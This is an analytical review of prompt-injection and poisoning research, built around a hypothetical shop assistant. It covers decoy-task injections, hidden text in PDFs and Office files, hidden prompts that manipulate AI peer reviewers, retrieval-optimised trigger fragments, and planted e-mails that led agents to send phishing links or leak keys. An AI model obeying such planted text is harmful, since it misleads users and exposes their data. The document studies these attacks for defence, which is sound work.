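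Some of these passages were true and others were false or hypothetical, and it is not obvious which kind should mislead a model more. *MisleadQA* (Wang, Chu and colleagues, 2026) compared true and false passages that supported the same wrong answer. Each of its 959 multiple-choice questions included an option to say that the information was insufficient. For example, if a question asked about California's minimum wage on a date in 2015, the true but misleading passage would give the figure for 2016, and the false one would give the 2016 figure as if it applied in 2015. The shop's equivalents would be a review that accurately reports last year's returns policy and a review that claims the old policy is still in force.

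Wang and colleagues tested six open models with 8 to 32 billion parameters, counting only questions that a model had answered correctly without any passage. When given only the true but misleading passage, the models chose the wrong answer it supported in 29.3 percent of cases, compared with 75.4 percent for the false passage. Excluding one model, OLMo-2-13B, lowers the average for true passages to 20.6 percent. When a passage with the correct answer was added, the models chose the wrong answer supported by the misleading passage in only 0.9 percent of cases if that passage was true, but still did so in 21.0 percent if it was false.

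The false passage misled the models 38.1 percent of the time when it came before the correct one and 3.9 percent when it came after. A retriever that ranked a false review above the shop's own returns page might therefore mislead a model much more often than one that ranked it just below. But Wang and colleagues placed the question before the passages, so the first passage was also the closest to the question. They can't tell whether being first or being closest to the question explains the result, and an application that puts the question last could behave differently.

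Instructing the models to use only applicable passages, and to abstain otherwise, reduced the errors caused by true but misleading passages from 29.3 to 15.1 percent. This was mostly because the models abstained more often, on 77.9 percent of questions, up from 12.2 percent. Even when the prompt contained only the correct passage, accuracy fell from 98.7 to 91.3 percent. This trade-off may be sensible for a medical assistant, but the shop's customers would often hear that the assistant couldn't help.

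These results may be out of date, even though the paper is from October 2026. The six models date from 2024 and 2025, and Wang and colleagues turned off the reasoning mode in those that had one. The models could already answer the questions correctly, so they had information that contradicted the false passage. A model has no such information about a particular shop's returns policy unless somebody puts it in the prompt. On the other hand, the wrong answer was among the listed options, which may have made it easier to choose than in an ordinary chat.

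### How large the losses are, and how to average them

Lee and colleagues also had a language model write a misleading passage for each of their problems. Their abstract reports a drop of up to 80 percent in state-of-the-art models, far more than Amiraz and colleagues found. The figure comes from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a small open model, and from how they averaged its scores. They used the harmonic mean, which gives great weight to low values. For example, the harmonic mean of 99 and 1 is about 2, while their ordinary average is 50.

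With misleading passages in the prompt, this model's harmonic mean over eleven tests fell from 32.4 to 6.3. Its score on one test of tool use fell from 10.2 to 0.8, which pulled the harmonic mean down sharply. The ordinary average of the eleven scores fell 45 percent, from 48.5 to 26.8. Gemini 2.5 Pro, the strongest of the seven models without distractors, lost 38 percent by the harmonic mean and 29 percent by the ordinary average. These are still serious losses, but all seven models date from 2025.

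The losses also varied widely between tasks. Misleading passages lowered Gemini 2.5 Pro's score on MuSiQue, a set of questions that each require several facts, from 87.3 to 37.4. On SealQA, another test of answering from retrieved material, the score fell only from 65.6 to 64.0. The difference may come from the tests or from how well the language model wrote each set of passages.

Lee and colleagues also claim that random text, with no hostile intent behind it, can undermine a model's alignment, meaning its tendency to behave as its developers intended. As evidence they cite Gemini 2.5 Pro's fall from 94.0 to 60.5 on BBQ, a test of social bias. But in their results table, 60.5 is the score with passages written to mislead. The score was 90.0 with a random document and 84.0 with a random conversation, so random text had some effect, but a much smaller one than the drop they cite.

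When they gave models tools such as a search function and a calculator, the models did better on clean problems and worse on those with distractors. They attribute this to models trusting tool outputs too much and carrying early mistakes into later steps. They also report that accuracy with distractors declined as models wrote longer chains of reasoning. This seems to conflict with the finding that a little reasoning made gpt-5.4 more stable. The results may differ because made-up words give a model nothing to reason about, while a misleading passage can supply the premises of a wrong argument. Harder problems also tend to produce longer reasoning and more mistakes, so the longer reasoning may not have caused the drop in accuracy.

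Telling a model to watch for distractors did little. For Qwen3-4B with misleading passages, the instruction raised the harmonic mean from 24.6 to 25.0. Reinforcement learning that rewarded only correct answers raised it to 31.5, and adding a reward for picking out the useful information in the prompt raised it to 33.4.

### Decoy tasks with a request

An attacker can also add another task to the prompt. In *Distractor Injection Attacks on Large Reasoning Models*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2025) planted decoy tasks in prompts for six models that write out their reasoning before they answer. The decoys were competition mathematics, programming problems, logic puzzles, sequences of brackets to complete and simple arithmetic. The models' real tasks came from five benchmarks covering general knowledge, mathematics, following instructions, using tools and judging which of two answers was better.

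On MMLU-Redux, the general knowledge benchmark, DeepSeek-R1 scored 89.2 percent without an attack and less than 1 percent with any of the five decoys. Claude 3.7 Sonnet fell from 99.0 to 84.9 percent with the most effective decoy, a logic puzzle. The difficulty of the decoy mattered little, and simple arithmetic often lowered scores as much as a competition problem did.

These results cannot be attributed to the decoys alone, because each decoy came with an instruction about how to answer. On multiple-choice questions, the model was told to pick option E regardless of the question. When judging two answers, it was told to favour one of them. Zhang, Xu and colleagues also tested plain injections, which carried the same kind of instruction without a decoy. The table compares the two conditions on MMLU-Redux.

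| Model | Accuracy without an attack (%) | Accuracy with decoy and order, lowest to highest of five decoys (%) | Accuracy with plain injections, average of four types (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 99.0 | 84.9 to 89.9 | 88.9 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 89.2 | all under 1 | under 1 |
| DeepSeek-Llama-8B | 63.2 | 17.1 to 58.8 | 50.4 |
| Qwen-3-4B | 80.3 | 7.9 to 23.1 | 15.3 |
| Qwen-3-8B | 84.0 | under 1 to 12.8 | 1.6 |
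| Phi-4-reasoning-mini | 74.9 | 2.8 to 15.1 | 13.1 |

For most of the models, the order alone was about as harmful as the order with a decoy. The very low scores also suggest that the order caused the harm. The questions have four options, so E is never correct, and a model confused by the puzzle could still get about a quarter of them right by guessing. A model that scores under 1 percent is almost certainly following the order. DeepSeek-R1's collapse is therefore good evidence that it followed planted commands, but not that decoy tasks distracted it.

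Adding a decoy sometimes seemed to make the injected instruction less effective. On the mathematics benchmark, plain injections cut Qwen-3-4B's score from 93.4 to 6.0 percent, but with a programming problem added as a decoy, the model still scored 55.4 percent. It may have spent its effort on the decoy and then returned to its real task, or it may have found a long block of unrelated code easier to recognize as foreign.

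The best evidence for distraction comes from the tool-use benchmark. Qwen-3-4B scored 56.4 without an attack and 56.6 with plain injections, but 34.5 when a logic puzzle accompanied the order. DeepSeek-R1 scored 49.8 without an attack, 46.2 with plain injections and 9.2 with a programming problem. Since the order did little by itself, the decoy probably accounts for most of these losses, though it may have worked by making the models more likely to obey the order. To separate the two effects, an experimenter would need to test a prompt with a decoy and a request to solve it, but no order about the answer to the real question.

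Zhang, Xu and colleagues had a language model judge how often each model was distracted, but these judgments don't separate distraction from obedience either, because a response that picks option E counts as distracted. The judge also labeled none of Claude's answers to MMLU-Redux with plain injections as distracted, although Claude's accuracy had fallen by 10 points. Something other than the order or the decoy may have lowered its score.

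All this text was in the user's message, so the results may not hold for passages that arrive in a tool's turn. The models also date from 2025, and Claude already resisted these decoys fairly well, so DeepSeek-R1's collapse is weak evidence about the assistants people use now.

### Longer reasoning, position and concealment

Decoys can make a model write much more even when they don't change its answer. On MMLU-Redux, DeepSeek-R1 wrote an average of 941 tokens per question without an attack and 4,928 with a competition mathematics problem in the prompt. Plain injections reduced the average to 542, presumably because picking option E takes little thought. On the instruction-following benchmark, a programming problem increased DeepSeek-Llama-8B's output from 2,110 to 28,718 tokens. Claude's output on MMLU-Redux hardly changed in length and was slightly shorter with some decoys. Operators usually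 pay for models by the token or run them on their own hardware, so they bear the cost of longer output whether or not the customer gets the right answer.

According to Zhang, Xu and colleagues, Kumar and colleagues (2025) showed in *Overthink* that simple decoy tasks in the material a retrieval system reads can make a model reason for much longer. The answer can remain correct, in which case a test that measures only accuracy would miss the attack and the customer would notice only a delay. Such an attack might suit someone who wants to run up the shop's bills, but it wouldn't help someone who wants to mislead its customers.

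The decoy's position in the prompt also mattered. Averaged over the models and tasks, accuracy fell by 48.7 points when Zhang, Xu and colleagues put the decoy at the start of the user's message, 52.5 in the middle and 60.4 at the end. They write in their abstract that decoys reduced accuracy by "up to 60%", which matches the average for the end position; the largest individual losses were greater. In *MisleadQA*, by contrast, false passages did more harm when they came first. The two studies used different layouts, and a command may work differently from a false statement, so neither gives a general rule about position. An attacker who plants a review can't choose its place in the prompt, since the retriever and the application's developer decide that.

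Zhang, Xu and colleagues had another model, Claude 4 Sonnet, sort the distracted responses by how openly they showed the influence of the planted text. In 75 percent of DeepSeek-R1's distracted responses, the reasoning followed the planted text but the final answer didn't mention it. The figure was 30 percent for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 36 percent for Qwen-3-4B. Many products show only the final answer, so their users would see what looked like an ordinary mistake.

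### Training models to ignore decoys

Zhang, Xu and colleagues also tried to train four of the smaller models to ignore decoys. They inserted decoys into ordinary requests from a public training set and collected responses from several reasoning models. A judge model identified the responses that completed the real task and ignored the decoy. After further filtering, they trained the models to imitate about 5,100 good responses. They also assembled 1,500 pairs of a good and a bad response to the same prompt, and trained the models to prefer the good one.

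Most of the improvement came from training the model to imitate examples. For Qwen-3-8B, average accuracy on MMLU-Redux with decoys in the prompt rose from 4.5 to 55.8 percent after this training, and to 57.8 percent after further training on pairs. Training on the pairs alone raised it only to 4.9 percent. The two stages together recovered about two-thirds of the accuracy lost to the attack, while accuracy without an attack fell slightly, from 84.0 to 82.1 percent.

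The other models benefited unevenly. Qwen-3-4B rose from 13.7 to 60.6 percent on the same benchmark, but DeepSeek-Llama-8B rose only from 30.2 to 39.0 percent. On the task of judging two answers, DeepSeek-Llama-8B got slightly worse, falling from 5.2 to 3.2 percent. Phi-4-reasoning-mini became much more accurate on MMLU-Redux, but its answers became more expensive to generate, because it wrote about 12,000 tokens per question with a decoy in the prompt, more than it had written under any of the attacks on that benchmark before training.

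Zhang, Xu and colleagues tested the trained models with only three kinds of decoy, all of which had also appeared in the training data, and always placed them in the middle of the message. The models may have learned to recognize these decoys and the orders attached to them without learning to ignore unrelated tasks in general. An attacker who knew about the training could try a different kind of task, or place it at the end of the message, where decoys had done the most damage.

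## Experiments with hidden text in files and web pages

Text planted in a file or on a web page reaches the prompt only if software extracts it. Attackers can exploit this step because the software can extract text that a person viewing the page would not see.

### Why people and software read different text

A PDF consists largely of instructions for drawing characters at set positions in a given font, size and colour. A viewer follows them to display the page. A text extractor collects the characters and usually ignores how they look, so a white sentence on a white page comes out like any other. Thienpreecha and Subramanian (2026), in *CrackedPDFs*, point out that extraction can discard the text's position, font and drawing mode. Neither the model nor a filter that checks the extracted text then has any evidence that a sentence was invisible.

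An extractor that skips the display rules in an Office file or web page also returns the text that those rules hide. Li (2026), in *When File Ingestion Misleads Language Models*, describes a Word, Excel or PowerPoint file as an archive of linked parts, with the text in some parts and the display rules in others. A web page likewise keeps its words in HTML and much of its appearance in style rules.

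Some applications instead turn each page into an image and have a model or an optical character recognition (OCR) program read it. The result is much closer to what a person sees, but most applications use text extraction, which is roughly a hundred times cheaper by Li's estimate. The table shows how each method typically handles hidden text.

| How the text is hidden | Text extraction | Reading an image of the page |
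|---|---|---|
| White letters on a white page | Passes it on | Leaves it out |
| Letters too small to notice | Passes them on | Usually leaves them out, depending on the resolution |
| Text beyond the edge of the page | Often passes it on | Leaves it out |
| Text that a formatting or style rule hides | Usually passes it on | Leaves it out |
| Comments in a web page's code, descriptions attached to images | Depends on the extractor | Leaves them out |
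| Characters that a doctored font displays as other letters | Passes on the stored characters | Passes on the displayed letters |

*When Your Reviewer is an LLM* (2025) used the last method, in which a person and the model read different text in the same place.

*Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Generated Reviews of Scientific Publications* (2025) directly compared the two ways of reading. Mistral's OCR tool passed on white text when it was given a PDF, but not when it was given an image of the page. ChatGPT also passed the white text on. Google's Gemini did not, apparently because its web service worked from images. The experimenters asked each chat assistant a question about the PDF's content to check whether the planted text had reached the model, before testing whether the model followed it.

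Li tested ten widely used extractors for Office files by placing unique marker strings in many parts of a document and searching the output for them. In 19 kinds of place, at least one extractor passed on text that readers don't see in the normal view, such as hidden slides, speaker notes and hidden spreadsheet rows. In 12 others, at least one extractor dropped text that readers do see. Two of the Word extractors dropped headers, footers and footnotes, so an attacker could put a safety limit in a footer, where a person would read it but the model would never receive it.

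Extraction can change even fully visible content. Li's example is a spreadsheet cell that stores 1,000,000 but displays $1,000 because its number format divides by a thousand. Six of the seven spreadsheet extractors returned the stored number. This is not prompt injection, because the file contains no instruction, but a model that reports the stored number as the budget will still mislead its user.

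### Attacks on data loaders

A RAG system extracts text from files with a component called a data loader. In *The Hidden Threat in Plain Text*, Castagnaro, Salviati and colleagues (2025) tested 19 techniques of two kinds on five popular loaders, using Word, HTML and PDF files. Content injection adds text that a reader can't see, for example by making it transparent or extremely small. Content obfuscation leaves the visible text unchanged but corrupts what software reads. Pajola's *PhantomText Toolkit*, the code published with the study, lists methods such as inserting invisible characters into words and replacing letters with look-alikes from other alphabets.

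The attacks succeeded against the loaders in 74.4 percent of 357 scenarios. This figure doesn't measure how often a model obeyed hidden instructions. It also doesn't measure how often those instructions got through the loaders, because it pools two kinds of attack. Injection succeeds if the hidden text comes out intact, while obfuscation succeeds if the genuine text comes out damaged, even if no hidden message is delivered.

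An attacker who knows which methods work would probably do better than the average. *Enterprise AI Security Analysis* reports that doctored fonts and look-alike letters worked every time, while text in a file's metadata mostly failed. It is a second-hand summary of the study, written by OwnYourAI, a company that sells security assessments.

Castagnaro and colleagues then attacked six complete RAG systems, including Google's NotebookLM and OpenAI Assistants, and again report high success rates. These tests are closer to a real attack because the planted material had to get through the loader and then affect the answer. But they date from mid-2025, and a vendor can change how its product reads files without notice.

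Li tested eight products in October 2026. One of the test files was a compliance report with a hidden sentence falsely claiming that the company held a security certification. Gemini, Claude, Microsoft 365 Copilot and two coding agents, Codex and GitHub Copilot CLI, repeated the claim in all ten trials. Claude Code repeated it in two, and ChatGPT and Google's coding agent Antigravity never did. Li counted a trial as a success only if the answer adopted the claim without mentioning a discrepancy, so a failure could mean that the sentence never reached the model or that the model flagged it.

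To separate the two, Li gave the extracted text directly to GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 and asked whether the company had any certification. All three repeated the false claim in all ten trials. The sentence looked like the rest of the report, so nothing marked it as false. Li concludes that the attack's success depends on how the file reaches the model, not on which model is used.

Another of Li's experiments complicates this conclusion. Li tested four models in Notion, a document application that lets users choose which model answers their questions. All four started from extracted text. Three repeated the hidden claim every time, but Grok 4.6 never did, because with that model an image of the document was also read. The choice of model mattered here because it determined how the file was read.

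### Hidden instructions in scientific papers

For a hidden instruction to work, the model has to act on the text and not just accept it as true, which is enough for a false claim. Much of the evidence on hidden instructions comes from peer review, where some authors have hidden requests for praise in their manuscripts in case a reviewer gives the paper to a chat assistant.

Torrielli, Locci and colleagues (2026), in *How to get your paper accepted by an AI reviewer*, ran 5,600 trials with ChatGPT and Gemini. They hid instructions in real papers from NeurIPS and ICLR, two machine learning conferences, all published before November 2022, when powerful chat assistants were not yet widely available. They varied the injection strategy and the instruction's position in the paper. ChatGPT followed the hidden instructions in 78 percent of cases and Gemini in 86 percent. The instructions could change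 a review's tone and recommendation, and they worked better near the beginning of the paper. An author can choose that position, unlike someone who plants a review in the shop's corpus.

These rates combine extraction and obedience. If the text arrives with probability *e* and the model then obeys with probability *o*, the experimenter observes the product:

e × o = 0.78

ChatGPT must have received the hidden text in at least 78 percent of the trials and followed it in at least 78 percent of those, because the two rates multiply to 0.78 and neither can exceed 1. The product alone doesn't show which step caused the failures.

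Gemini's 86 percent is surprising, since its web service had missed white text altogether in the 2025 parser test. Google may have changed how Gemini reads PDFs, or Torrielli and colleagues may have accessed Gemini or hidden the text differently. One test of a product doesn't reliably predict how it will behave a year later. *When Reject Turns into Accept* (2025) converted papers to Markdown, a plain-text format, on the grounds that commercial chat platforms process files equivalently. The earlier Gemini result suggests that this isn't always true.

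*Give a Positive Review Only* (2025) placed small white text at the bottom of the last page of each of 100 ICLR papers and ran every file through the same text extractor before five models reviewed it. The researchers say their findings apply to the whole pipeline, and that a system that reads pages as images would not expose the model to the attack.

It can also be hard to tell whether a model obeyed a hidden instruction. *Publish to Perish* (2025) tested a hidden request, taken from real papers, for a positive review that mentioned no negatives. GPT-4o listed negatives anyway. Its reviews were positive, but it had also rated the same papers very highly without the hidden text, so the researchers could not attribute the positive reviews to the request.

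*Invisible Text Injection*, a May 2025 experiment with medical manuscripts, tested three commercial models with three ways of prompting and four versions of a manuscript, each with and without hidden text, for a total of 72 combinations. The hidden text raised acceptance to nearly 100 percent and made the models worse at finding scientific flaws. A general tendency to give kind reviews can't explain these differences, because the experiment compared altered and unaltered versions of the same manuscript.

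### Using hidden text to catch AI reviewers

Torrielli and colleagues also suggest that conference organizers can use hidden instructions defensively. An organizer can hide text in each paper asking the reviewer's model to include an unusual phrase, then search the submitted reviews for it. The Transmitter's *Scientists decry conferences use of hidden prompts to snare AI peer reviews* (2026) quotes critics who object to treating reviewers as suspects. It also reports that a similar effort at ICML 2026, another machine learning conference, caught hundreds of reviewers misusing language models, according to Nihar Shah, the conference's scientific integrity chair.

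If such a request worked as often as Torrielli and colleagues' instructions did with ChatGPT, it would miss 22 of every 100 reviews that ChatGPT wrote. If the model received the request but did not follow it, a second request with different wording might catch most of those 22. But if the software never extracted the hidden text, a second request hidden in the same way would also fail.

Hidden text can also become visible by accident. A NeurIPS reviewer named Auer told The Transmitter that he sometimes converts PDFs to Word files, which reveals some hidden prompts. He initially rejected the first paper he reviewed because of them, although the organizers were using hidden prompts themselves.

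### Two informal tests

Two people have published their own tests of recent assistants. Both tests are too small to give a success rate, but they show how far the planted text got.

For *Hidden prompts in web content*, Saxton (2026) made a fake council web page about bin collections and planted six instructions in it, five hidden and one written as a visible note to AI assistants. The instructions included running a command, e-mailing his configuration files to an outside address and telling him that the £52 subscription was free. The extractor dropped two, one in an HTML comment and one in an image's description. The other four, including the visible note, reached the model.

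Saxton then asked his own AI system about the bins in three ways, one of them through an agent that could write files and send e-mail. Each time, the system gave the right price, listed the four instructions as untrusted text and followed none of them. With four instructions and three ways of asking, it had twelve chances to obey. Even if these were independent, an attack that worked one time in five would have about a 7 percent chance (0.8¹²) of failing all twelve times, so the test can't rule out a fairly high success rate. It also covered only one page and one person's system.

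*The Attack That Arrived as a Footnote* (Howard, 2026) reports a different result with an algebra quiz. Howard made two PDFs that looked the same, each with five numbered problems and an optional challenge. One also had invisible text containing a sixth problem, a request for the model to identify itself, a request involving a cryptographic signature and a phrase from *The Shining*. He gave each PDF to Claude and to OpenAI's Codex and asked for a complete answer sheet.

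Both assistants solved the sixth problem and noted that it was in the PDF's text but not on the visible page. Neither followed the other hidden requests. They may have treated the extra problem differently because it resembled the work Howard had asked for, while the other requests were plainly aimed at an AI. Howard ran each version only once per assistant, so a larger experiment would have to test this guess.

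The sixth problem is also a mild case of injection, because the assistants still completed the whole quiz and the extra answer would waste only a moment of a teacher's time.

### What an attacker gains by hiding text

Hiding an instruction doesn't make a model more likely to follow it. Once an extractor converts a document to plain text, white text and black text are the same to the model. Saxton's visible note and three of his hidden instructions all reached the model, and all four failed. The planted instructions that DeepSeek-R1 followed were also visible.

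Hiding text helps it get past people. Suppose the headphone shop lets outside sellers upload PDF manuals, and an employee glances at each one before it enters the corpus. The employee lets through 10 percent of manuals with a visible planted instruction and 95 percent of those with a hidden one. The extractor then keeps all visible text and three-quarters of hidden text. With these invented figures, a visible instruction enters the corpus 10 percent of the time and a hidden one about 71 percent of the time (0.95 × 0.75).

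If nobody checks the manuals, hiding the instruction makes the attack less likely to work, because the visible instruction always gets in and the hidden one gets in only 75 percent of the time. If the shop reads manuals as page images, the hidden instruction never gets in.

Software can also detect hidden attacks by comparing the extracted text with the visible page, though hidden text alone doesn't prove bad intent. In a sample of real Office files, mostly from government sources, Li found hidden text in 7 percent of Word documents and speaker notes in 71 percent of presentations. A shop that rejected every file with hidden text would reject files from many honest sellers.

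## Experiments on getting planted text retrieved

Once a planted review or web page is in the corpus, the retriever still has to select it. The attacker can usually influence that selection only through the text's wording.

### The score a planted passage has to beat

A retriever that ranks by cosine similarity passes the K highest-scoring passages to the model. A planted passage gets in if

cos(q, p) > s(K)

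where q is the question's embedding, p is the planted passage's, and s(K) is the K-th highest score among the honest passages.

Suppose the shop's assistant uses K = 5, and the five best honest passages for the question about opened headphones score 0.91, 0.88, 0.85, 0.81 and 0.78. An attacker plants a review that contains only a request to solve an arithmetic puzzle. It scores 0.31 because it has nothing to do with headphones or returns, so the retriever doesn't pass it to the model. The attacker then puts the same request into a review about returning opened headphones, and the whole passage scores 0.82. It ranks fourth and displaces the honest passage that scored 0.78.

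The retriever scores the passage as a whole, so relevant sentences can get an irrelevant one retrieved. In a rough model, a passage's embedding is the average of the embeddings of its parts, weighted by length. With axes chosen so that the question is at (1, 0), the puzzle request is at (0.31, 0.95) and the sentences about returning headphones are at (0.96, 0.28). If those sentences make up 65 percent of the passage, the average is about (0.73, 0.51), which scores 0.82. If they make up half, the score falls to 0.72 and the review misses the top five. An attacker therefore has to devote much of the passage to the subject, or find wording that has more weight in the embedding than its length implies.

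### A command and the fragment that carries it

Chang, Bao and colleagues (2026), in *Overcoming the Retrieval Barrier*, looked for wording that would get planted text retrieved. They point out that most earlier tests of indirect injection guaranteed that the model would see the planted text. In some tests, the user asked about the latest e-mail, which the attacker had sent. In others, the corpus contained only the malicious text.

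The researchers used 11 collections from BEIR, a standard benchmark for search systems. The collections cover subjects such as finance, news and scientific abstracts, and range from 26,000 to 8.8 million documents. The researchers drew 100 questions from each collection, planted one text per question and checked whether it reached the top five results. Each text was a command to answer "Yes" whatever the question. On its own, the command never reached the top five in any collection.

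They then split the planted text into two parts. The attack fragment carries the command, and the trigger fragment in front of it serves only to raise the similarity score. An automated search produced a trigger for each question. With ten-token triggers, the planted text reached the top five results for 94.1 percent of questions on average. The average fell to 63.0 percent with five tokens and 28.4 percent with three.

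The abstract describes retrieval as "near-100%", which fits eight of the 11 collections. The retrieval rates for the other three were 87.6 percent for TREC-COVID, 77.5 percent for ArguAna and 74.0 percent for MS MARCO. ArguAna's "questions" are whole arguments averaging 193 words, so ten tokens may be too few to match them. In further tests with about 15 tokens, the rate on the harder collections typically exceeded 80 percent.

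The attack's success depended on how highly the competing honest documents scored, while the size of the collection made no visible difference. Chang and colleagues measured this competition by the score of the fifth-best honest document, the s(K) of the condition above. It averaged about 0.64 in NFCorpus, a medical collection where the attack never failed. In MS MARCO, it averaged 0.75 for questions where the attack succeeded and 0.82 where it failed. The shop is therefore probably most exposed on questions that its own pages barely cover. A question about returning headphones may have a dozen good passages competing for five places, while a question about an obscure adapter may have one.

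Producing each fragment took at most 150,000 calls to the embedding model, which cost $0.21 with an OpenAI model and up to $0.76 with one from Alibaba. At the OpenAI price, an attacker could target 100 questions for $21.

### What the attacker has to know

The attacker in these experiments needed to add a text to the corpus, know the question or something close to it, and query the embedding model. They didn't need to see the corpus or know which language model would write the answer.

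Rewording the question did little to stop the attack in most collections. When Chang and colleagues had another model paraphrase the questions, the retrieval rate for planted text usually fell by less than ten percentage points, although in TREC-COVID it fell to about 44 percent. Attackers who prepared for several phrasings at once reversed these drops. An attacker can also guess many real questions without seeing users' messages, such as a headphone shop's customers asking about returns.

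The embedding model is harder to guess. Chang and colleagues tested eight embedding models on a single collection of financial questions and report near-perfect retrieval when the attacker optimised for the model in use, though elsewhere they report 80 percent for OpenAI's model. Fragments made for one model often failed on another. Those made with a small Qwen model worked 10 percent of the time on OpenAI's, while those made with OpenAI's worked 74 percent of the time on average across the eight models.

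The fragment's position also affected retrieval. With most embedding models, a fragment optimised for the start of the text still worked over half the time when the researchers moved it elsewhere. With OpenAI's, moving it 20 tokens into the text cut retrieval from 80 percent to almost nothing. An attacker who plants a long document can't be sure where in a passage the fragment will end up, because they don't know where the shop's software will split the document.

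Chang and colleagues also tried two defences that examine or alter the documents. One flags text with high perplexity, a measure of how unpredictable the text is to a language model. Planted texts averaged 154.1 and legitimate ones 46.6, but a simple edit lowered the planted texts' average to 14.4. The other defence masks random words, which made almost no difference because it rarely removed enough of the fragment. They didn't test rerankers or hybrid search, which combines embeddings with keyword matching, and they acknowledge that either might weaken the attack. Many working systems use one or both, so the 94.1 percent figure applies to a simpler retriever than an attacker may face.

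### From a retrieved e-mail to a leaked key

Retrieval is only useful to an attacker if the model then follows the instructions in the text. Chang and colleagues first tested this with 11 open models from the Qwen3, Llama 3 and Vicuna families. When combined with its trigger fragment, the command to answer "Yes" succeeded in nearly every combination of model and collection, often close to 100 percent of the time.

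The researchers then built an e-mail assistant on GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, and gave it a mailbox from the Enron corpus, a public archive of a collapsed energy company's e-mails. Another model wrote ten questions that the mailbox's owner might ask, such as how the company confirmed deals with brokers. The researchers planted one e-mail for each question. The assistant often reworded the question before searching, but it still retrieved the e-mails with trigger fragments in almost every trial.

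The success rate then depended on the request. The command to answer "Yes", which was very effective against the open models, worked on GPT-4o in 2 percent of trials. An e-mail telling the assistant to send a phishing link to all the user's contacts worked in 92 percent, and a request to run a program that would send out a secret login key worked in 4 percent.

The key-stealing attack succeeded far more often in a second design, where one agent plans the work and hands parts of it to others that search, write code or run it. The planted e-mail led this system to send out a dummy key in 72 percent of trials, and in 80 percent when the e-mail also repeated the user's question. (The abstract gives "over 80%", but the results table gives exactly 80.) The researchers suggest that the agent running the code had less reason to refuse because it saw only a request from another agent, never the suspicious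 e-mail.

The optimised trigger fragment can't explain all of this result. An e-mail that repeated the question without the fragment also reached the top five every time, and the system leaked the key in 56 percent of trials. When the researchers put the command directly into the system's context, the figure was 58 percent. The rise from 56 to 80 percent can't come from more frequent retrieval, since both e-mails were always retrieved. The researchers propose that agents may be more inclined to act on text that closely matches the question, but with ten questions and five runs of each, some of the difference could be chance. The test shows that one e-mail can be enough to leak the key, and suggests that in a single person's mailbox, crude methods of getting retrieved may work about as well as optimised ones.

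### PoisonedRAG and Rag 'n Roll

Two earlier studies reached different conclusions about how often planted documents change an answer. In *PoisonedRAG* (2025, first posted as a preprint in February 2024), Zou, Geng and colleagues tried to make a system give a chosen false answer to a chosen question, such as naming Tim Cook as the chief executive of OpenAI.

They derived two conditions for each planted text. The retriever must select it for the target question, and the model must give the false answer when that text is its only context. They wrote a separate part of the text to meet each condition, much as Chang and colleagues later did. When the attacker could neither inspect nor query the retriever, they used the question itself to get the text retrieved. To change the answer, they used an ordinary-looking passage that asserted the falsehood. The passage contained no command, so the attack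 is poisoning rather than prompt injection by Liu and colleagues' definition.

Zou and colleagues planted five texts per question among 2,681,468 genuine ones from Natural Questions, a set of real search queries answered from Wikipedia. The system gave the chosen false answer 97 percent of the time. The planted texts' share of the corpus, about one in 536,000 for each question, matters little when only the top few passages reach the model.

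De Stefano, Schönherr and Pellegrino (2024), in *Rag 'n Roll*, tested whole applications, including the software that cuts documents into passages. They used 119 questions, one false document for each question, and 3,000 unrelated pages as background. Their attacker didn't know which models the system used and could guess roughly what a user would ask, but not the exact words. To reflect the uncertainty about wording, they prepared each document for one version of a question and tested it with another.

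Most attacks succeeded about 40 percent of the time across the configurations tested, or 60 percent if answers giving both the true and false versions also counted. In the default configuration, only two of the five methods came close to 40 percent. The simplest of them, repeating the expected question just before the false statement, did best at 38.7 percent. The rate fell to 23.5 percent when the repeated question was at the beginning of the document, where splitting the document into passages could separate it from the false statement.

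Unoptimised documents did better than Chang and colleagues' results might suggest. A false, unoptimised document changed the answer in 19.3 percent of cases and produced a mixed answer in another 18.5 percent. Planting two or more worked about as well as planting one optimised document. The results of the two studies are compatible because a false article about a song or a battle is already on the subject of the question, while a command to answer "Yes" is not. When Chang and colleagues planted plain misinformation, it reached the top five results for 46 percent of questions in MS MARCO, 56 percent in Natural Questions and 100 percent in HotpotQA.

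### Why the success rates differ

The table sets these results side by side.

| Study and attack | Planted texts per question | Attacker's knowledge of the question | Aim | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zou and colleagues | 5 | Exact wording | Chosen false answer | 97% |
| Chang and colleagues, repeating Zou's method | 1 | Exact wording | Chosen false answer | 58% |
| De Stefano and colleagues, optimised document | 1 | Subject, but not wording | Chosen false answer | About 40%, or 60% with mixed answers |
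| De Stefano and colleagues, plain document | 1 | Subject, but not wording | Chosen false answer | 19%, or 38% with mixed answers |
| Chang and colleagues, several agents | 1 | Question, but not the agent's rewording | Leak a dummy key | 80% |

The number of planted texts probably explains much of the gap between 97 and 58 percent. If the retriever gives the model five passages and the attacker has planted five effective ones, the prompt may contain no genuine passage that contradicts them. With only one planted text, the other four passages are genuine. Chang and colleagues found that the retriever selected their single text 99 percent of the time, so the attack must have failed mostly because the model didn't give the planted answer. The comparison isn't exact, since they used a small, old model, Llama-2-7B.

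Fasolino (2026), in *In RAG We Trust?*, measured how the number of bad passages affects a model when an attacker doesn't need to get them retrieved. The retriever chose three passages, and Fasolino altered some of them before they reached the model, as an attacker might after breaking into the software between the retriever and the model. A typical change replaced Paris with Madrid as the location of the Eiffel Tower. The model was a compressed Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters.

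| Passages altered, out of three | Correct answers lost (%) | Answers that repeated the false detail (%) | Answers that declined to commit (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.4 | 0.0 | 31.3 |
| 1 | 35.7 | 10.8 | 34.8 |
| 2 | 54.0 | 23.5 | 46.0 |
| 3 | 72.0 | 15.2 | 62.9 |

Fasolino calls the figures in the second column the "fooled rate", but the model often lost the right answer without accepting the false one. With three altered passages, it repeated the false detail in only 15.2 percent of answers and more often said that it lacked information. It did so partly because it had been told to answer only from the passages, an instruction it followed so strictly that it declined every time it was given three irrelevant passages. An attacker who wants the model to repeat a particular lie would therefore succeed much less often here than the fooled rate suggests, although losing the right answer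 is enough for an attacker who only wants to spoil it.

The experiment is small, with 37 distinct questions, and the interval around the 72 percent runs from 51.5 to 92 percent. The editing rules worked only on passages that contained something they could change, so the rows include different mixtures of questions, which may explain some of the rise. Fasolino discloses that a programming error in an earlier version of the study left one altered passage in every supposedly clean trial. The new version withdraws several claims, including a ranking of the kinds of alteration.

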